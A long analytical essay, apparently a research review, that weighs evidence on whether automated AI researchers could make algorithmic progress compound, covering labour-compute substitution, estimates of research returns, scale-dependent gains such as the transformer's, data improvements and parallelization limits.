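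Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how much research benefits from greater intelligence and on how AI systems differ from people. They would rather measure directly how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. In one version, they multiply the compute used to run AI systems as researchers by a factor for the quality of the model. The estimates they cite imply that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI, has the same effect as increasing that compute by 16 to 35 percent.

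This avoids specifying the whole formula, and it is probably the best way to track what is happening now. But a forecast still needs an estimate of σ. If labour and experimental compute are complements, each gain in capability will add less as the number of automated researchers grows, and a measurement taken today won't show how quickly that happens.

### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labour. In this scenario, the supply of chips would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra chips to run the copies.

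The researchers thought AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most saw the time taken by experiments as the main limit. One said tests already had to wait for chips. But they disagreed about how much would be gained by planning experiments better. One argued that many people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a team that could pick them more often would gain a lot.

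The researchers were more optimistic about small experiments, where the main constraint is often the time it takes to write the code. One warned that some methods work only at large scale, citing generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. Another said that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, uses little compute and depends more on talented people.

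The 2024 interviews in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* also suggest that labour was holding back many projects. Participants spent much more time on coding and debugging than on forming hypotheses or planning, and most thought that automating the engineering would greatly speed up their work. AI systems have since taken over much of the coding, so compute may well limit more projects now than it did then.

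For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some participants saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth. The interviews didn't produce an estimate of how much a shortage would slow progress.

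Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two said the difficult part was telling good ideas from bad ones. If those two are right, how far labour can replace compute depends largely on whether AI systems learn to judge ideas without testing them.

The table converts some of these guesses into values of σ, using equal weights. Its last row comes from the survey that Dwarkesh Patel cited. The values depend on λ, which is below 1 if doubling research effort less than doubles progress.

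| Researchers' guess | σ if λ = 1 | σ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 times the labour, 2 times the pace | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 900 times the labour, 20 times the pace | 0.9 | about 7 |
| A thirtieth of the compute, a third of the pace | 1.8 | 0.7 |

If λ is 1, the guesses about extra labour imply that labour and compute are complements, while the guess about lost compute implies that they are substitutes. If λ is 0.5, the guess about lost compute implies that they are complements, while the most optimistic guess about labour implies very easy substitution. So even if researchers' guesses were accurate, we couldn't work out σ from them without a separate estimate of λ. The conversion is also rough because the Forethought interviews were about the overall pace of AI progress, and part of that progress comes from growth in training runs, which extra researchers wouldn't speed up.

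These groups are small and aren't typical of the field. Forethought found its five through existing professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. I would be surprised if many of them had worked with a mix of staff and chips close to the one in the scenario.

### Trials that could measure it

Companies could learn much more about how far labour can replace compute by deliberately varying the two. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment would separate the effects of staff and chips, which have always grown together. The drawback is that a company would have to leave some teams short of people or chips for long enough to affect their results.

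The cheapest alternative they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would show whether the inputs are complements. Suppose a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from doubling the researchers and 1.4 times from doubling the compute. If σ is 1, doubling both should give 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82 times the progress. A higher answer, such as 1.9, means that each input is worth more when the other is plentiful, so they are complements, while a lower answer, such as 1.7, means they are substitutes. This comparison works for any value of λ.

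As with the factory data, a doubling is too small a change to give a precise estimate of σ. No manager could guess accurately enough to tell a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1, and a trial would need very many teams to detect the difference.

AI labour makes much larger changes affordable. A company could give some teams of agents 100 times as many tokens as others while holding their experimental compute fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, research effort would then rise less than 4-fold if σ were 0.7 but about 30-fold if it were 2. The company could distinguish these outcomes even in a noisy trial, but it would also have to estimate λ, for instance by increasing tokens and experimental compute together for another set of teams.

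Agents might also stop making progress because they had run out of good ideas, which would look the same as a shortage of chips. To tell the two apart, the company could give some of the stalled teams more compute for experiments but the same number of tokens. If their progress picked up, a shortage of chips had been limiting it.

The trial would also have to show whether useful tests need more compute as the largest training runs grow, because the two models in Whitfill and Wu differ on that point. Teams could look for improvements to AI models of several sizes, and the company could check each improvement on a much larger AI model than the team had used. If the compute needed to find a reliable improvement rose in proportion to the size of the target AI model, Whitfill and Wu's second model would be more accurate. If it rose much more slowly, automated researchers could learn a lot from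 small tests, and a fixed stock of chips would limit them less.

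## How far past algorithmic progress needed growing computing power

Past inventions in AI could have depended on computing power in several ways. Researchers may have needed a lot of compute to come up with an idea or to check that it worked. Or they may have found and checked it with little compute, but seen large gains only in models that took a lot of compute to train. People often treat these as one claim, although they have different consequences for a company whose stock of chips stops growing. If finding or checking ideas takes a lot of compute, the company will make fewer inventions. If it takes little compute but the ideas help most in large models, the company can keep inventing, but it loses the extra gains from using old ideas in ever larger models.

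The transformer took little compute to find and became more valuable with scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) added up the compute for every model that Google's researchers trained for their 2017 paper and got about 4 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 running at full speed could do that many in about 11 hours.

### Gains that grow with scale

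Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a modern transformer that was tiny by current standards, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns). They then swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error in predicting text.

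| Modern component | Alternative | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The 2017 transformer's encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each update | The 2017 schedule | less than 1.05-fold |

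These savings overlap. Four of the changes should together have cut compute 3.55-fold, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. Going back to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, brought the total to 7.9-fold. The team took further gains from other studies: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold total gives about 76-fold, far less than 22,000.

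The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

transformer error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the error that would remain even with the best possible model, because no model can predict text perfectly. The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that the LSTM needs a multiple of the transformer's compute that grows in proportion to C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. The table follows from the two curves.

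| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 2.5-fold |
| 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15-fold |
| 10^18 | 9 × 10^19 | 90-fold |
| 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3,200-fold |

A researcher who compared the two designs at 10^14 operations would have seen a useful gain, but no sign that one of them would take over the field.

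At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget the team uses for 2023, the estimated algorithmic gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text 3.7, and everything else 2.6. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Over eleven years, the gains average about 2.1-fold a year at the larger scale and 1.3-fold at the smaller one. People training small models may have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

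Some of what people measure as algorithmic progress therefore needs no new ideas. If a company trains the same kind of transformer every year, and its training runs grow at the historical rate, the transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, even though the company's methods haven't improved.

The exact totals are unreliable. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the work, which Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference, gave 6,930. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, so a well-tuned one might do better than the curve predicts. But the advantage already grew within the range the team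 tested, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's reading of the data.

Other innovations may depend on scale more than these experiments suggest. The team estimated that the gain from mixture-of-experts models is at most 2-fold at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate much larger gains: 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Their estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

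Forethought also used the earlier version of the paper to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if training runs had stayed the same size. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, doubling every 7 months. With every run held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. So holding training runs fixed roughly halves the speed of progress. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. The estimate also doesn't show how fast progress would have been with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers had more chips for their experiments each year.

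Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2, which is hard to fit into this account. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and matching it now takes a smaller training run than it did in 2019, so growth in scale can't explain the gain. Software that makes better use of the chips may explain part of the difference, because it also reduces training time, which is what they measure. If the rest is real, later improvements have added up to much more at modest scale than the experiments on single components suggest.

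A statistical study reaches a conclusion closer to that of Gundlach's team. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, which separates the effects of compute, methods shared across the field, and methods particular to one company. Scale alone explained 80 to 90 percent of performance among the most capable models, while better methods mattered considerably more for less capable models. But if the best methods work mainly in large models, this kind of regression may attribute to scale gains that also required those methods.

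### What the inventions cost to develop

None of these studies measures how much compute researchers needed to find an idea. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) made a first attempt to measure this. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, two open models from 2024 whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the figures. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, given in the table as an equivalent number of H100s.

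| Innovation | Use | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales signals between layers | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Runs attention faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | negligible | 50 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so the researchers didn't have to train a model to find out whether it would still learn, but they needed enough chips to try the method briefly at full size.

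Among the other innovations, the compute behind each paper grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Computing got cheaper by only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. The largest training runs grew faster still, by four- to fivefold a year according to an Epoch AI estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If both trends held for five years, the compute behind a typical innovation would shrink about 18-fold as a share of the largest run. That counts against the assumption that useful experiments always use near-frontier compute.

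Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The same was true of a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Counting innovations could mislead if the half that exceeded the limits had produced most of the gains. But on Gundlach's figures, the transformer mattered far more than any other innovation in the period, and it used about a hundredth of the hardware that the eight-H100 limit would allow.

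The catalogue leaves out a lot of compute, though. It covers only successful ideas and published experiments. I don't think the early inventions needed much compute even if we count failed attempts. If twenty failures had preceded the transformer, each using as much compute as the paper's own experiments, a modern H100 could still have run the whole search in less than ten days. The larger omission is the later and often much bigger tests that persuaded companies to build an idea into their best models. Barnett counts only the paper that introduced the idea. He also excludes post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret.

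The computing power needed per innovation is also rising. If the catalogue's trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. A leading developer could supply many times that amount, but it would need a million spare H100s to give 1,000 to each of a thousand competing teams.

### DeepSeek

US export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, so DeepSeek has had fewer for its research than its American rivals. It still came close to matching OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself. That share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. Still, a team with few chips can evidently develop methods good enough for a leading model. The shortage may even have helped by pushing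 DeepSeek's researchers towards ideas that save compute.

The other 12 innovations came from elsewhere, and DeepSeek could read about them for free. Before DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, OpenAI had also shown that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense. Epoch AI thinks distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, may have helped too, though it doubts that distillation fully explains how Chinese companies have been catching up.

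DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a company can follow close behind the leaders with fewer chips. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the leaders would move if nobody could get more chips, both because there would then be fewer tested ideas to borrow and because having fewer chips than a rival is different from having a number that never grows.

### How well small runs predict large ones

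The compute needed to check an idea depends on how much developers can learn about a large model from a small test. The best-known failure of small tests and one of their best-known successes both concern how to divide a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a series of smaller training runs to work out how to divide compute between model size and training text. They concluded that with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times as large and the text only 1.9 times as long. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise and found that the two should grow at more similar rates, with the model about 2.8 times as large and the text about 3.5 times as long. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the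 parameters, was trained on about four times as much text, and performed better.

The older rule did little harm at small scale. According to a formula in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, the saving from switching to the newer rule is only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. A company that checked the older rule at 10^20 would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Chan and colleagues base their optimism about extrapolation on these two papers, but the first also shows how a small error in a slope can grow.

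Some methods can't be tested on small models. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to train reasoning models, rewards a model for successful attempts, so a model too weak to succeed even occasionally can't learn from it. According to Forethought, small models trained this way also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Other methods look better in small tests than they do with more compute. Forethought mentions a study which found that data filtering, the removal of low-quality text, helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

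Larger experiments can also make good ideas easier to recognise. A new method has to compete with an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a gain of 20 percent can disappear if the first attempt is slightly wrong. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, instead of 1,000 times. Researchers with plenty of compute therefore need less research taste to notice what works. If compute were fixed, automated researchers would have to compensate by interpreting the results of small experiments more carefully.

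There is some reason to think small experiments could predict how well a design will scale. Gundlach's team detected the difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs using models of under 30 million parameters, by training each design at many sizes instead of comparing them at one. Their slope for the transformer, 0.093, falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found. Automated researchers could run the same kind of test on thousands of new designs. But Gundlach's team already knew which two designs to compare and that the transformer had scaled better. For an unfamiliar design, a slope measured on such small models might be wrong by enough to make the prediction useless.

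### How much of the progress was better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily, choose to suit particular tasks, or generate with other models. If he is right, most of the gains did not come from inventions in network design.

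*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares how much newer text and newer model designs reduce the compute needed for training. Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 operations of training compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold. Switching from the design of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, an open model, reduced it 3.7-fold. By their annual figures, both changes together reduced it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate reductions would give.

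That is 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate of threefold. Patel and Han think their models were too small to show gains that depend on scale. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older text from 2019, perhaps because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose.

Data quality may also matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so its training text has to be chosen carefully. A large one can absorb lower-quality text, and if its developer filters too strictly, it has to be trained on the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger and more varied supply. Patel and Han add that efficiency is a poor measure of what research on model design has achieved, because much of that research kept training from breaking down as models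 and clusters of chips grew. Such an innovation might save no compute in a small model but be necessary to train a large one. Its value depends on growing compute even more directly than the transformer's does.

Better data could still raise capability when training runs stop growing. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than methods that depend on scale. This is some of the best evidence that progress doesn't need ever larger training runs. But OpenAI, for one, was spending far more on research compute by then, so it isn't evidence of progress on a fixed stock of chips.

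Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that many past improvements in data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. At the scale of Patel and Han's study, each trial takes a few hours on an H100. But most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same web archive, and choosing more carefully from a fixed supply can improve results only up to a limit. Beyond that, developers would depend on text and tasks that AI systems generate, and Patel and Han didn't test how well those work.

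## Whether the gains would compound or fade

If automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, the company would make a decade's progress every year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks even this one-time speed-up could be dangerous. In a speed-up that feeds itself, every improvement makes the automated researchers more productive, so the next one comes sooner and the pace keeps rising without new chips or staff.

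The equation for algorithmic progress gives the condition for this. The growth rate of algorithms is F^λ / A^β, where F is research effort and A is the quality of the algorithms. If AI systems do all the research, compute for experiments is never scarce, and the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to A, then F = cA for some constant c:

growth rate = c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β (r is above 1), the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

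The constant c, which depends on how many researchers the company's chips can run, affects only how fast progress is at the start. A company with ten times as many chips would start faster, but the condition for its progress to compound or fade would be the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. More compute, money or staff can speed up progress without making it compound, so rapid progress alone isn't evidence of compounding. Progress can also start to compound before anyone can see it speeding up.

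### How fixed chips change the condition

Whitfill and Wu work out what happens when research also needs compute for experiments and the supply of compute is fixed. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

If σ is above 1, a large enough workforce can replace almost all of the missing compute. Effort then grows roughly in proportion to the number of researchers, and the condition for the gains to compound is still λ > β.

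If σ is exactly 1, effort is K^γ L^(1 − γ). With compute K fixed, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by only 2^(1 − γ), so the condition becomes (1 − γ)λ > β, or r > 1/(1 − γ). This means r must exceed 2 if compute and researchers have equal weights, and 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds.

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Near that ceiling, extra researchers add almost nothing, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI. The history of other technologies also counts against it, since steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

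These conditions describe the long run. A company with σ a little below 1 could accelerate for some time before the ceiling mattered. If compute stays at its starting level of 1, and L is labour as a multiple of its starting level, progress is speeding up at a given moment if:

r > 1 + (γ/(1 − γ)) × L^(−ρ)

The table gives the r that a company would need, with a compute weight of two thirds.

| σ | At the start | With 1,000 times the labour | With 1 million times the labour |
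|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.06 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.91 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 40 | about 750 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published central estimates of r, all between 0.8 and 4. With 1,000 times the labour, none of these estimates is high enough to sustain acceleration in the bottom three rows.

The table assumes that better algorithms increase the number of researchers but not the number of useful experiments. If both rose in proportion to A, research effort would too, and the condition would again be r > 1 for any value of σ. As before, this wouldn't hold if only near-frontier experiments were useful.

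### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. Algorithms seem to have improved at a roughly steady rate while research effort grew, and Ho and Whitfill use this pattern to estimate r. For the growth rate F^λ / A^β to stay constant, λ times the growth of effort must equal β times the growth of A. So r is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of effort, both measured in logarithms. If algorithms become four times as good each time research effort doubles, r is 2.

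Nobody measures research effort directly. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published each year in a field, as listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of algorithmic progress per field, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it to fit the data. They chose fairly uninformative starting ranges, under which steady exponential growth was a typical outcome.

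The central estimates for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The table lists the other two fields alongside three estimates by other researchers. Its ranges come from different methods, so they aren't strictly comparable. The last column gives r(1 − γ), which must exceed 1 for the gains to compound when σ is 1 and compute is fixed.

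| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | After allowing for fixed compute (σ = 1, γ = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.42 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.40 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.36 |
| Computer chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 0.28 |

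Chess has the best data on results, because programs have played rated games for decades. It also has the lowest estimate, but a chess program is much narrower than a language model, and improvements to it may run out sooner.

Ho and Whitfill base the two-thirds weight on OpenAI's 2024 budget. The company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59 percent. That share rises to about 75 percent if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their company stock and a wider range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 67 percent. Allowing for fixed compute therefore divides every estimate by about three. All the central estimates fall below 1, though the top of the range for language models would still be 1.07.

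The threefold cut depends on σ being exactly 1. If σ were well above 1, the cut would shrink towards nothing as the workforce grew, and if σ were below 1, the cut would keep getting larger. So until someone measures σ, we can conclude little about a company with a fixed stock of chips from an estimate of r between 1 and 2, and the calculation doesn't show that the returns are too low.

### Growing compute in the historical estimates

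Apart from the threefold cut, estimates based on papers or authors have another problem. They attribute all progress to people, although the researchers also had more computing power each year. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 can show how much this matters. Research staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on compute 3.7-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold (0.85, 1.3 and 1.1 in natural logarithms).

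If we count only staff, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If we count both inputs and give compute a weight of 0.67, effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Counting compute moves the estimate from above the threshold to just below it. If the supply of chips is also fixed in the future, r falls to about 0.32.

Growing compute could also have inflated the measured improvement. Forethought estimates that progress would have been about half as fast if training runs had stayed the same size. If so, r would also halve, which would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95 before allowing for scarce experiments. This correction might be too large, because Forethought's estimate rests on very small models, but it's the same size as the gap people are arguing about.

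Other errors could mean the true value is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out post-training and better software around the model. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others, such as residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network and came to language models from computer vision. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of effort and raise r. And if more capable AI systems can do things that no number of weaker ones could, counting researchers understates what those systems add.

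Ideas that pass between companies affect the condition for acceleration as well as the estimates. In Burtsev's model, progress can compound across an industry even if it wouldn't within any single company. For instance, suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each company's gains would shrink from round to round if it worked alone, but together they would make 1.1 improvements for every one in the previous round. This requires ideas to leak or be published quickly, but companies that automate their research may become more secretive.

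Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they propose experiments instead. One would test how much of the progress came from better data. Another would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how much they invent. A third would check whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. They warn that the third would need enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Patel and Han have since answered part of the question about data by comparing old and new training text, though only for small models. I expect the trial with random budgets to be the most useful for estimating r on fixed chips.

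### Tenfold faster progress in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right and nothing else slowed it. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

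For progress to become ten times as fast, A must double log2(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace of gains from software. The total is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, algorithms would be 512 times as efficient, and progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks. The table compares this with a version in which compute is fixed, σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds. In that version, the exponent of A is 1.40/3 − 1.01 = −0.54.

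| Doubling | Months it takes, compute never scarce | Months it takes, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 20 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 91 |

The assumption that compute never becomes scarce therefore matters most. Chan and colleagues say they left out limits on compute and data for simplicity.

The timing also depends on other inputs. A doubling every 4.5 months is a gain of more than sixfold a year, about twice the older standard estimate of about threefold. With the older estimate, the same calculation gives about 29 months. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models assume that λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data can't determine λ and β separately, only their ratio, but the timing depends on the difference between them.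 If both were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, and progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

The example is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and so assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of automated researchers would have no immediate effect. If automation immediately tripled the pace, progress would reach ten times today's pace in less than five months.

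That initial jump also matters when compute is fixed and progress eventually fades. Suppose automation multiplies research labour a thousandfold. With σ at 1 and a compute weight of two thirds, effort rises tenfold, and with λ at 1.40, progress begins at 25 times its old pace. It then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old pace when algorithms are about 380 times as efficient. Reaching that level takes just under a year, compared with more than three years without automation. If λ and β are both half as large, it takes about 19 months. If σ is 0.7 instead, progress returns to its old pace before algorithms are four times as efficient.

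A company can therefore get several years of progress in about a year even if its gains don't compound. People who expect r to fall below 1 with a fixed stock of chips can expect a very fast year without contradicting themselves, as long as σ isn't much below 1.

### How many researchers can work at once

The equation for algorithmic progress oddly implies that a large enough workforce could double the quality of algorithms in five minutes, because it assumes that more effort always speeds up progress. This didn't matter for the economies that economists developed such models to describe, which grow by a few percent a year. It might matter for a company that replaced thousands of researchers with millions.

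*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds the missing limit: a larger research workforce helps only if someone can divide the research into different tasks, have people or AI systems do them at the same time, and put the results together. Twice as many factories can make twice as many cars, but two research teams that invent the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

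He calls the means of dividing and recombining work *parallelization technology*. One example is the software that lets a team of AI agents coordinate. At any moment, this technology limits how many researchers can contribute usefully, and useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to use them. The outcome then depends on how fast the technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
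- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the algorithms themselves, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In the 17-month example, the number of researchers doubles with each doubling of A. Because r is about 1.4, progress would still accelerate if the number who could usefully work together rose by only 70 percent each time, but with the same r it would slow down if that number rose by 50 percent. So a historical estimate of r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion, though in Trammell's model a value below 1 still rules one out when inputs are fixed.

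Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Developers might eventually train copies to think differently from each other. Even if adding more copies stopped helping, AI systems could still speed up research by becoming better at it.

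Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. The problem could be speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Researchers could see at what team size the extra agents mostly repeated each other's work, and whether better coordination software raised that size. Starting every team from the same code would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

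This test seems cheap and useful, although NanoGPT would be a fairly easy case. Its training runs are short and success is measured by a single number, so agents can work separately and compare results quickly. Research on a new kind of model would probably reach the limit with a smaller team, because a result may take weeks and is harder to interpret.

### The time each round takes

Some delays don't shrink however many researchers a company has. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous step, so extra chips let a company do more runs at once, but beyond a certain point they can't shorten a single run. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest runs can currently take three months or more. In the 17-month example, the third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days.

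Ord studies what such delays do to an intelligence explosion. Under the usual equation, growth reaches infinity on a particular date when r is above 1. In the 17-month example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. They expect the model to fail before that date, but to describe the acceleration well until then.

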